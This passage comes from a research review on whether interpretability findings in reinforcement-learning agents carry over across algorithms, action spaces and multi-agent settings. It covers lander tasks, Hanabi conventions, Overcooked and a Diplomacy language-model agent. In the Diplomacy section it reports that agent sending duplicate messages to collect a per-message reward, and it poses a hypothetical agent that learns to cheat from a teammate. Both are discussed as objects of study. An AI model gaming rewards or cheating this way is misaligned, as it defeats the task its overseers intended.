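One plausible reason is that remaining bricks mean future points, which an action value has to include, while a policy only has to rank the actions. But the dueling formula shows that an error that shifts every action value equally doesn't change the agent's choice. Recolouring the bricks ruined the DQN agents' play, so the bricks must have affected the ranking as well. The algorithms also differed in their settings, not just their loss, and Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the replay buffers, which store the past experience DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

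In LunarLander the algorithm seems to matter less. *ReShap* found vertical velocity to be the most important input for DQN, PPO and A2C agents. This may be because the same few quantities determine both the lander's likely score and its best action, whereas in Breakout the bricks affect the future score far more than they affect where the paddle should go. If so, agreement between algorithms in LunarLander is weak evidence that they would agree elsewhere.

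Changing the task while keeping the algorithm can shift attention just as much. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles and press one of four buttons. Agents relied more on sensing their own posture than on vision when the buttons stayed in place, and paid significantly more attention to the buttons when the buttons moved ($p = 0.009$). The moving version was much harder, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4 for the fixed version, so the agents also differed in skill. Still, a posture feature that guides the arm to a fixed button isn't enough on its own once the button moves.

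Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, provide some evidence to the contrary. They trained feed-forward and recurrent networks with two algorithms in six environments, from LunarLander to a four-legged walker, using ten seeds for each combination. One algorithm was PPO, and the other was DQN where actions were discrete and SAC elsewhere. In a layer of 64 units, they measured causal emergence, roughly how much the whole layer predicts about its own future beyond what its parts predict. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely changes in causal emergence during training pointed toward higher reward.

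The scores differed between tasks, but not significantly between architectures or algorithms. They ranged from 1.00 in LunarLander to −0.95 in Crafter, a survival game, with 0.35 in a two-legged walker. Each score summarises a whole layer, so it could stay the same if two units swapped functions, or if the layer represented speed in one network and height in another. Pigozzi and Levin therefore show that one broad statistic is fairly robust to the choice of architecture and algorithm, but what individual features do could still differ greatly.

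### What should change with the action space or the number of agents

In these comparisons, the quantities that networks encode carry over better than the roles of their parts. Both Sokoban networks contain a plan, both world models contain the ball's position, and PPO's actor and critic each keep at least 90% of the available information about returns. The networks differ in where they encode the quantity, how they compute it and what it affects. Part of this contrast comes from the tests, because a probe is enough to show that information is present, while showing a part's role requires an intervention. There are exceptions, such as the additive network that failed to separate the positions on the ring.

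Roles that follow from the wiring are the easiest to predict. A feature that reaches only a separate critic, or only the value stream of a dueling network, can't change a trained agent's action in any environment. But a new action space often forces new wiring. The dueling formula averages over a list of actions, and a throttle has no such list. In critics that take the action as an input, features can mix state and action. Multiplicative memory would change as well. With several throttles $a_k$ in place of a choice between actions, the natural extension is

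$$s_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_k W_k x_t\Big)$$

A craft coasting with every throttle at zero would then lose its memory, so a designer would have to add a term that does not depend on the action. Features for coasting might therefore look quite different.

Roles that follow from the loss should persist when the action space changes, if the loss stays the same. With PPO, the actor should still contain mainly information about actions, and the critic should still contain mainly information about the level and the return, as the continuous-control tasks in the actor-critic study suggest. But researchers often replace DQN with SAC when they move to continuous actions, so any change in roles could come from the new loss. When other agents are present, the return depends on what they will do later, while the best action may depend only on what they are doing now. The critic should therefore contain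 more information about the other agents than the actor does, especially if the critic receives every agent's observations. The difference should be smaller in tasks such as merging into traffic, where choosing a good action requires predicting what other drivers will do.

Roles that depend on the task are the most likely to change when other agents are added. A lone lander that receives all eight inputs can act without remembering the past. Those inputs don't include another pilot's intentions, just as the partially observed lander's inputs didn't include its spin, so the agent can only infer them from how the other craft has been moving. If the agent uses its memory for this, erasing that memory mid-flight should reduce performance more when another craft is nearby than when the lander is alone.

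## How other agents change what a feature means

When a lander is the only agent, the physics stays fixed unless someone edits the simulator. If there is a second agent, the outcome of an action depends partly on that agent's policy, which can change if the agent is trained further or replaced. A feature in the first agent's network can then stop predicting what it used to, even though that network hasn't changed.

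### The transitions one agent faces

Suppose agents $i$ and $j$ act at the same time, and let $p(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j)$ be the probability of the next state given both actions. Agent $i$ controls only its own action. One can treat the other player as part of the environment, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does for self-play, and the transitions that agent $i$ faces are then an average over the other's policy:

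$$p^{\pi}(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^j} \pi^j(a^j \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j)$$

Imagine two delivery drones that approach a narrow gap from opposite sides. Drone 1 can go or wait. Getting through earns 10 points, a collision costs 50, and waiting earns nothing. If the partner yields with probability $y$, going is worth

$$10y - 50(1-y) = 60y - 50$$

With a partner that yields 90% of the time, this comes to 4 points, so drone 1 learns to go. Suppose its network has a unit that is active when the other drone is five metres from the gap and that raises the score for going. A researcher who watches recorded flights might label the unit "the gap will be clear", and the label would be right nine times out of ten.

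Then someone replaces the partner with one that yields only 20% of the time. For the same inputs, the unit has the same activation and the same effect on the output. Drone 1 still goes, but going is now worth $-38$ points and the label is right one time in five. A label that described only the input, such as "the other drone is five metres away", would have stayed accurate. Labels that describe what a feature responds to are therefore more likely to stay accurate when the partner changes than labels that describe what happens next.

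The same formula explains why an agent's results can change when neither the agent nor the environment does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this point about expected return, which may shift whenever the other agents update. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that single-agent methods suffice when the other agents follow fixed policies. A partner with memory complicates this, because its memory then belongs to the state. An interpretability result from an agent with fixed partners is therefore a single-agent result about an environment that includes those partners.

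World models mix the partner's habits with the physics in the same way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. To predict the next state, the agent has to predict that its partner will put an onion in the pot and that the pot will contain one more onion as a result. A feature for "one more onion soon" depends on both predictions. If the feature fails with a new partner, the model may still represent the kitchen's rules correctly.

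### Features that represent other agents

Drone 1 could do better by working out which kind of partner it has. Suppose half of all partners yield 90% of the time and half yield 20% of the time. Before it has any evidence, the average is 55% and going is worth $-17$ points. If it has watched this partner yield twice, the chance that the partner is the polite kind rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.95$$

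The expected chance of yielding is then about 87%, and going is worth 2 points. A feature for the partner's type therefore helps a drone that trains with both kinds of partner, but not one that always trains with the same partner.

An early example of this general sort of feature comes from Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018). In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, they trained 30 agents together on capture the flag, a team game in a 3D arena. Each agent received only its own view of the screen and the game points, and the maps, teammates and opponents varied. They fitted probes for 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently. The probe for whether both flags lay dropped away from their bases had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.70 for an agent trained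 by self-play.

They also found a neuron that was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. Many neurons carried this information jointly after about 45,000 games, but a single neuron carried it by about 200,000. A search for single-neuron concepts could therefore fail on an early copy of the agent and succeed on a later one.

This is good evidence of readability and fairly good evidence of meaning, though players can see their flag status on the screen, so the network may have had less to infer than the label suggests. The neuron's role is harder to judge. Following a flag-carrying teammate became common midway through training and had mostly disappeared by the end, at 450,000 games. If the neuron guided this behaviour, it may have stopped doing so while keeping its meaning. Removing the neuron from copies of the agent saved at different points in training would show whether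 this happened.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for signs that agents represent each other's plans. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. The agents output real-valued accelerations, so the study combines continuous actions with other agents. The researchers trained linear probes on each agent's hidden layers to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up on.

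In the standard version, a probe could predict agent 3's goal almost perfectly without using the activations, because agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which each agent covered one landmark. Shuffling the agents' positions in each other's inputs at the start of every episode prevented fixed assumptions about which agent goes where. The probes then reached 50–70% accuracy from the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worse on the second hidden layer and on the raw observations.

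Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model intentions. The probes could also be decoding something simpler, such as which landmark each agent is nearest to, which would explain why they beat chance at the first time step. A layer of 128 units with random weights might also make this information easier to decode than the 14 raw inputs do, so an untrained network would be a useful control.

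Fixed-goal partners would be a good test of the two readings, because they head for their landmark however far away it is. The researchers used such partners to test behaviour. They placed one agent from the standard version with two partners that always went to the same landmarks, leaving one landmark free. Agent 3's team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was. Shuffling during training made success much more even. This fits the drone example, because varied partners give an agent a reason to pay attention to what its partners do.

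In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent had one extra action, which told the partner which job to do. Probes on the agent's memory could not recover the partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on, even though the reward had no term for the partner.

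When the researchers took away the agent's power to assign jobs, the probes became much less accurate, doing even worse than on an agent that had trained with only one partner. The kitchen and the range of partners were the same, so how well the probes could read partner speed depended on whether the agent could act on it. An agent that can't assign jobs may also see less of how its partner handles each one, which could explain some of the gap. The probes' training and test data also contained the same partners, so a probe could succeed by recognising individual partners rather than reading speed on a general scale.

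Memory clearly helped these agents. In a version where they could not see their partner at all, recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, while memoryless agents delivered 1.08. But agents that can't see their partner also need memory to keep track of the kitchen, so this difference doesn't measure how much the information about the partner helped. Erasing only that information from memory would measure its contribution.

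### One network shared by several agents

In many multi-agent systems, all the agents run copies of one network, and each receives a label as an extra input. The label is usually a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own position. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that no neuron in such a network belongs to a particular agent. For agent $i$, the first layer computes

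$$h = \text{ReLU}(W o^i + u_i + b)$$

where $o^i$ is the observation, $u_i$ contains the weights from the agent's label, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The label just adds a constant to each unit, but this is enough to switch a unit on or off.

A feature can therefore do opposite things in two agents that share every weight. Suppose a first-layer unit $x$ measures how fast another drone is approaching, from 0 to 5, and the second layer also receives the label identifying each drone. In that layer, unit A computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for drone 1 and $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, which is always zero, for drone 2. Unit B does the reverse. If A raises the score for turning left and B raises the score for turning right, increasing $x$ makes drone 1 turn left and drone 2 turn right. A researcher who pooled both drones' flights would find no overall preference for left or right and might conclude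 that the feature has little effect on turning.

*Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can give every agent its own optimal policy if the observations identify the agent. In practice, training often doesn't reach those policies. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares separate and shared networks in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. The table gives average rewards.

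| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Labels helped the agents differ, but not by much. Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting updates. When two agents see similar things but need to act differently, an update that improves one makes the other worse. The conflict nearly vanished when the network received only the label, and in the game that called for different actions, the agents did better with the label alone than with the label and observation together. How much a label changes a feature's role therefore has to be measured in each network, for example by feeding it a recorded observation, changing only the label, and checking whether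 the feature's effect on the action changes.

The paper's solution is a second network that generates a full set of weights for each agent from that agent's label. This method is competitive with others across 22 scenarios, but it removes the main convenience of shared weights for interpretability. Unit 12 can have different incoming weights in different agents, so finding what it represents in one agent doesn't establish what it represents in another.

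### Critics that see more than the actors

Training often uses information that the agents will lack later. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, in which each agent acts on its own observations but learns with the help of global information. With a centralised critic, Tessera and colleagues write the update for agent $i$'s policy as

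$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ depends on the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all the agents, while agent $i$'s policy depends only on its own history $h^i$.

Suppose the partner drone receives a private instruction to yield or not to yield, which the critic also receives as input but the actor does not. Going is then worth either 10 points or $-50$, and a critic feature for the instruction accounts for all of the difference. Over many updates, going averages 4 points, so the actor learns to go. A feature that is decisive in the critic can therefore be absent from the actor. If the instruction affects something the actor can observe, such as the partner's speed, the actor may learn to use a feature for that instead.

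In a single-agent task, the actor and critic usually receive the same observation but retain different information from it. A centralised critic, however, receives inputs that the actor never gets. Only the actors run after training, so finding a feature for a teammate's hidden state in such a critic is no evidence that the trained team uses that information.

Methods without an actor have a related problem. In a value decomposition network (VDN), each agent computes its own action values, and training fits only their sum to the team's return:

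$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h^i, a^i)$$

The parts have no fixed level of their own, like the streams of a dueling network without the subtracted mean, so a feature that raises all of agent 1's values equally doesn't necessarily mean that agent 1 is contributing more. QMIX, a more general method, combines the values with a mixing network whose weights are never negative. Poupart and colleagues reasonably suggest looking for groups of agents with similar roles in that network, but they leave this to future research. The agents don't need the mixing network to act, so any groups found there would have to be checked against what the agents do.

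### Conventions

Agents that train together can also settle on an arbitrary meaning for a signal. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without talking and score a point if they pick the same one. A pair that trains together soon agrees on a lever and scores 1 every time, but two players from different pairs have a one in ten chance of a match.

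Hanabi, a cooperative card game, allows far more such agreements. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. The best possible score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, all of which build on an existing algorithm called SAD. They then paired agents from different training runs, which they call cross-play.

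| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD, other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD, extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the first row play nearly perfectly with their own partners but very badly with each other's. In one game, a SAD agent hinted the fifth colour, which meant "discard your first card" in its own training run. Its partner came from another run, where the same hint meant "play your second card", and interpreted it that way.

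A network in either run could have a unit that is active when it receives this hint. The hint could be decoded from the unit in both runs, and the label "partner hinted colour five" would fit both, but the unit's effect on the agent's action would differ. Suppose that amplifying the unit raises the log-odds of playing the second card by 4 in half of all runs and lowers them by 4 in the rest. The average effect is zero, even though the unit has a large effect in every run. With landers, extra seeds may at least give a better estimate of a common effect, but here there is no common effect to estimate.

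The runs differed in both network architecture and seed, so seed alone may not explain the collapse. The score of a self-play agent from earlier work fell much less, from 23.99 with its training partner to 20.99 with partners that differed only in seed. Conventions can diverge a lot or a little, and you can't tell which from the score with the training partner.

Other-play reduces the problem by making some conventions useless. Renaming the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so during training the method pairs each agent with a partner under a random renaming $\phi$:

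$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. An agreement that singles out the fifth colour stops working, because the partner may see that colour as the second, but agreements that treat all colours alike still work. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best other-play agent. Still, people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, so other-play removed something that had confused humans too.

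The form of the input also matters. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), agents that read the game as text scored about as well with partners trained from other random seeds as with themselves, even though they had trained by ordinary self-play. This is possibly because words such as "discard" have related meanings before training begins, unlike numbered inputs.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write policies as programs and improve them by self-play alone. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 points with their training partners and $-55$ with partners from other runs (cross-play). Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 with their training partners and 137 with programs from separate sessions. On all six layouts, a coding agent had the highest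 cross-play score.

So incompatible conventions result from how agents train, and are avoidable in tasks with several agents. Conventions are also easier to study when the agents are programs. If a signal's meaning is written in the code, a researcher can compare two agents' conventions by reading it, whereas comparing two neural networks would require probes and interventions in both.

### When a partner makes up for a missing feature

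In a team, the result of an ablation also depends on how the other agents react. Suppose two cooks deliver 10 soups each. A researcher removes a feature for "the pot is ready" from cook 1, who now delivers only 4. Cook 2 finds more full pots waiting and delivers 15. The last column gives the necessity score, the share of the team's performance lost.

| What the researcher does | Cook 1 | Cook 2 | Team | Necessity |
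|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | – |
| Removes the feature from cook 1 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Same, but cook 2 repeats its recorded actions | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Removes the feature from both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.60 |

The figures are invented, but they show how the same feature can look trivial or essential depending on the experimental design. In the second row, the team's score alone suggests that cook 1 hardly uses the feature, although cook 1's own output has fallen by 60%. The last row shows what happens if the cooks share one network and the researcher edits its weights, which affects both cooks. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different effects, so a study has to specify which effect it measured.

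Trained agents do adapt to each other in this way. Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced an agent's partner halfway through an episode, switching from one that prepared ingredients quickly to one that served quickly. The agent reassigned the jobs, and soup production recovered. An agent that can adjust to a partner with different abilities may also adjust to one with a missing feature, though the switch was not an ablation.

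Partners can also make an ablation look more damaging. If removing a feature makes a Hanabi player discard an unusual card, its partner may read the discard as a signal and make a mistake. The drop in the team's score then includes the effect of the partner's mistake.

Holding the partner's actions fixed removes both effects, but only works for a short time, because after a few seconds cook 2 may be repeating its recorded movements with nothing in its hands. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) argues instead for rerunning the rest of the game with both players free to respond. A changed action alters the history on which both players base their later choices, so an experiment that doesn't rerun the game can miss the consequences.

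The agents are language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that choose between two options, A and B, over ten rounds. The models switched options between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time when they could exchange a non-binding message before each round. In two of the models, the researchers found a direction that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. When they removed it at every choice of action in the Prisoner's Dilemma and let the games play out, the models switched more often than in unedited games from the same seeds.

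This is rare causal evidence from inside interacting agents. The study removed the direction whenever either player chose an action, so the result describes the pair. Removing it from one player at a time would show how much the other compensates. In a separate test in the same study, the effect of a message on how steadily a model played depended on what the partner had just done, which suggests that the partner's behaviour matters here too.

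### Diplomacy and language-model agents

Poupart and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability work on multi-agent reinforcement learning was only anecdotal. They called for wider use of methods that study a trained network directly, including SAEs, steering and circuit analysis, and listed uses from debugging single agents to decoding messages between agents. They acknowledged that most of these uses are speculative and warned that the methods can produce convincing illusions.

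Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied SAEs to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. Their agent is a large language model, Qwen3-235B. It acts by writing text, such as messages to other players and commands that submit its orders, so it is very different from both a lander and a robot. The researchers trained it in two long reinforcement learning runs, only one of which improved.

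The features also come from a different language model than the agent. Yan and colleagues fed the game transcripts to Gemma 3 and used an existing SAE for that model. A feature for "imperial titles" therefore shows that Gemma's activations register such titles in the transcript, but not what happened inside Qwen as it wrote them. The method tags behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that they left causes and the model's internals largely untested.

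The features were sometimes useful as tags. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent, and late in training it began to send duplicates. The features showed that it had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In another analysis, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game distinguished the successful run from the failed one at the sixth batch of training, while the rewards diverged only at the ninth. This analysis compared only one run of each kind, which is too few to establish the feature as a reliable warning sign.

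The study tested whether the features help people by having three developers of the Diplomacy environment rate 54 hypotheses about how the agent had changed during training. The hypotheses came from single SAE features, groups of related features, and a language model's summaries of the games. The developers rated 85% of the hypotheses from grouped features and 90% of those from summaries as helpful.

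A second experiment tested this directly by asking 32 people to guess which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Accuracy improved for 7 of 12 grouped features and for 1 of 6 summaries. About half would be expected to improve by chance, so 7 of 12 is weak evidence that the grouped features help in general. A hypothesis about imperial role-play raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28. These individual figures are rough, because each hypothesis received only about 15 responses and some excerpts did not contain the behaviour it described. Still, what experts found plausible differed enough from what helped people to cast doubt on any study that validates its labels by asking whether they sound right.

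Language models made better use of the grouped features, and 26 of the 29 significantly improved an automated judge's guesses. Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model that played France, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a $t$ statistic of 2.91 from ten games per condition. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, 2.91 fits twenty games per condition, and ten would give about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

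Some of the hypotheses probably hold only for these opponents. For example, one hypothesis was that the agent increasingly turned against Germany, which may reflect how the model playing Germany behaved. If so, the pattern would disappear with a different opponent, just as the drone's label failed with a different partner.

Transcripts also can't show how a partner changes a language-model agent internally. Suppose an agent that rarely cheats on its own starts to cheat after it sees a teammate get away with it. Its network might have represented "this task can be gamed" all along, in which case the teammate changed the feature's role in the agent's behavior. Or the feature might have become active only after the agent saw the teammate cheat. Telling these apart would require recording the agent's activations before and after it sees the teammate cheat.

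## How to test whether a finding carries over

The most direct test would take one feature found in the discrete lander agent and look for it in other agents that each differ from that agent in one respect. Four searches of recent preprints in December 2026 found no study that tracks a feature across discrete, continuous and multi-agent settings. The searches did not cover multi-agent interpretability separately, so they may have missed one.

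Some studies come close to testing whether an interpretability finding carries over. *ReShap* applied one attribution method to three algorithms in LunarLander and two Atari games, but it examined inputs, not features, and only in agents with discrete actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* took rules from a small warehouse and tested them in harder ones. The rules for the "load" action still applied at a high rate, but those for the other actions applied less often, so part of a finding can carry over when the rest does not. However, these rules describe the agent's behaviour, not the network's internals.

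### A feature to follow

"Descending too fast" is a good candidate. Every lander receives vertical speed as an input, but it has to combine speed with height to tell whether it is falling too fast. Let $h$ be the height above the ground, $v$ the downward speed, and $a$ the rate at which the craft slows with its main engine at full power. The height left over after an emergency stop is

$$m = h - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

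The craft is descending too fast if, with its main engine held on, it would stop less than a small margin above the ground. The researcher should set this margin before looking at any network. One way to get the label is to restart the simulator from a recorded state, hold the main engine on, and record how far above the ground the craft stops.

Recorded flights can't separate this feature from speed or height, so the researcher has to construct test states. If $a = 0.5$, a craft falling at 0.6 needs a height of 0.36 to stop, and one falling at 0.2 needs 0.04. Among the four combinations of these speeds with heights of 1.0 and 0.3, only the fast, low craft is descending too fast to stop. A unit for speed would be active in both fast cases, and a unit for height in both low ones.

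### Four landers

Four versions of the lander can share the same craft, physics and eight observations, and PPO can train all of them.

| Version | Actions | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One of four per step | – | – |
| Six-action | Main engine on or off; side engines off, left or right | Standard | Firing two engines at once |
| Throttle | Two real numbers | Six-action | Graded commands and the form of the output |
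| Divided | The same six combinations, split between two agents | Six-action | Having a partner |

The six-action version separates the two changes that the throttles introduce. It is also the right baseline for the divided lander, which has no throttles.

The divided lander is the one that Simmons and colleagues published in October 2026. One partner controls the main engine and the other the side engines, and neither can land the craft alone. At each step both receive the same reward,

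$$R_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - 0.3\,m_t - 0.021\,k_t$$

where the symbols mean the same as in the standard reward. The side engines cost less than usual because they run at 70% power. A crash costs both partners 100 points, whoever caused it. A landing earns 100 points, minus a penalty that starts at 25 just outside the landing zone and reaches 100 at the edge of the screen. For a clean comparison, the lone six-action agent should have the same side-engine power and the same penalty.

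The main-engine agent receives its partner's last action as a ninth input, so the lone agent should receive its own last side-engine action. The lone agent should also have memory, as the paired agents do.

Having a partner slightly changes what "too fast" means. The main engine pushes along the craft's own axis, so it brakes less when the craft tilts. If full thrust is twice the craft's weight, an upright craft decelerates at $g$. A tilt of 0.5 radians reduces this to $(2\cos 0.5 - 1)g \approx 0.76g$, so the craft needs 32% more height to stop. A lone lander can straighten up as it brakes, but the main-engine agent depends on its partner to do so. A feature that reflects this would respond when the descent is too fast for the current partner, and its threshold would shift with a slower partner.

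The side-engine agent can't brake. If its network also has the feature, the feature's readability and meaning would have carried over, but its role would have to be different. It might make the agent straighten the craft so that the main engine points down.

Simmons and colleagues start most of their main-engine agents from a copy of a lone agent's network, with a new output layer. This lets a researcher follow the same direction in activation space through the later training, but a feature that survives may be left over from flying alone. In one of their baselines, both partners learn together from scratch. Finding the feature there would be stronger evidence that teamwork gives rise to it.

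### Walking bodies and teams

Moving from the lander to a simulated hopper or cheetah changes the body, the observations, the number of motors, the reward and the contact with the ground. A failure could come from any of these changes, though a success despite so many changes would be strong evidence that the finding carries over. Success across the four landers is weak evidence, but a failure there points to a particular change.

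An intermediate step would be to train landers with engines of different strengths and give the network the engine strength as an extra input. If the feature becomes active at the same spare height for every engine, the network has learned something like the formula for $m$, not just one boundary between safe and unsafe descents.

For a walking body, the researcher has to decide what corresponds to "descending too fast". It could mean that the torso is falling too fast for even the strongest push from the legs to stop it before it reaches the height at which the episode ends. But the available push depends on posture and is zero while the body is in the air, so no single value of $a$ will work. The researcher should settle the definition before examining the network, because with hundreds of features, one will probably fit some version of it.

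The next step can be to divide control of the cheetah, as with the lander. One agent controls the front leg and another the back leg, and the researcher compares them with a single agent that controls both. This isolates the partner's effect in a second kind of body. A team with separate bodies, such as two walkers carrying a beam, adds another body to each agent's observations and new ways to collide, so any change in the feature could come from the harder task as well as from the partner.

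### What would count as transfer

The four kinds of claim need different measurements. The table gives them for the lander.

| Claim | Measurement | Evidence of transfer | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Accuracy of a new linear probe for "too fast" on new flights | It beats probes on the raw inputs and on an untrained network | It does no better than they do |
| Meaning | The feature's activity over constructed speeds and heights | It follows spare height | It follows speed or height alone, or something else |
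| Use | Crashes and landing speed after removing the feature in flight | More damage than from almost any random direction | No more damage than from random directions |
| Role | Change in vertical speed over the ten steps after amplifying the feature | The craft brakes more | The craft brakes no more, or less |

If removing a feature does more damage than removing any of 100 random directions, the $p$-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If it does no more damage, the network may have a backup of the information elsewhere. Before concluding that the agent doesn't use the information, the researcher should remove every direction from which a linear probe can read spare height, then fly the craft again. For a critic, the researcher would measure the feature's role by its effect on the predicted return, which should fall when the feature is amplified.

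Testing a feature's meaning also involves checking whether it is active in all the cases its label covers, which people often overlook. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new text similar to the examples that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. This check is much easier with a lander. For a feature labeled "descending too fast", a researcher can generate thousands of states in which the craft is doing so and count how often the feature is active. If that share falls from 90% in the discrete lander to 30% in the throttle lander, the label may still be right whenever the feature is active, but the feature now misses 70% of the cases the label covers.

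### Matching features between networks

Each training run can encode the same quantity in different units, so unit 12 in one lander's network need not correspond to unit 12 in another's. To test whether a feature reappears, a researcher first has to look for its counterpart in the other network.

The simplest way to match features between two of the four landers is to run both networks on the same states and correlate every feature in one with every feature in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The states should include the constructed ones, or a height feature in one lander may be paired with a speed feature in the other. For the divided lander, the partner's action can stay at "off".

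The matching algorithm pairs every feature with another, even when the two are a poor match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features between SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the same language model. In one comparison, encoder and decoder matching chose the same counterpart for 67% of features, but only 2% had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both. In another of their SAEs, one moderately similar pair matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

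Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per state and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

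CKA is a poor way to look for one feature. Suppose a layer varies equally along ten independent directions and has a tenth as much variance along an eleventh, which represents "too fast". If a second layer lacked only that eleventh direction, its CKA with the first would be 0.9995. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that scaling or duplicating features can lower the score of two layers that are exactly aligned by the paper's definition. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular estimate of CKA can be very low for perfectly aligned representations when computed from only some of the neurons. Researchers can avoid that error in lander networks by using every unit.

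Scores can also be too high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated networks get a positive CKA, which grows with layer width and shrinks with the number of samples. If $d$ units vary independently and with equal variance over $n$ states, the score for two unrelated layers is about $d/(n+d)$. For 128 units, the score is about 0.20 with 500 states and 0.01 with 10,000. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers inflates the score further, especially in deep networks. They correct for this by shuffling the rows of $Y$ many times, recalculating the score each time, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. With landers, one should shuffle whole flights, because consecutive states are nearly identical and shuffling them one by one would make the chance level look too low.

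A third approach translates one network's activations into another's. *R3L* (2024) describes each state by its similarity to a set of anchor states, which gives different networks a common set of coordinates. It uses these coordinates to combine the image-processing part of one agent with the action-choosing part of another in CarRacing, a driving game. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) includes versions of the game with scrambled actions and with the idle action removed. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead fits an affine map, $h_B \approx M h_A + c$, from one agent's activations to another's.

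Besides matching features, such a map $M$ could predict which direction represents "too fast" in the throttle lander. If $d$ is that direction in the discrete lander, the predicted direction is $Md$. The researcher can amplify $Md$ in the throttle lander and see whether the craft brakes. A map fitted to shuffled pairs of states would be a good control.

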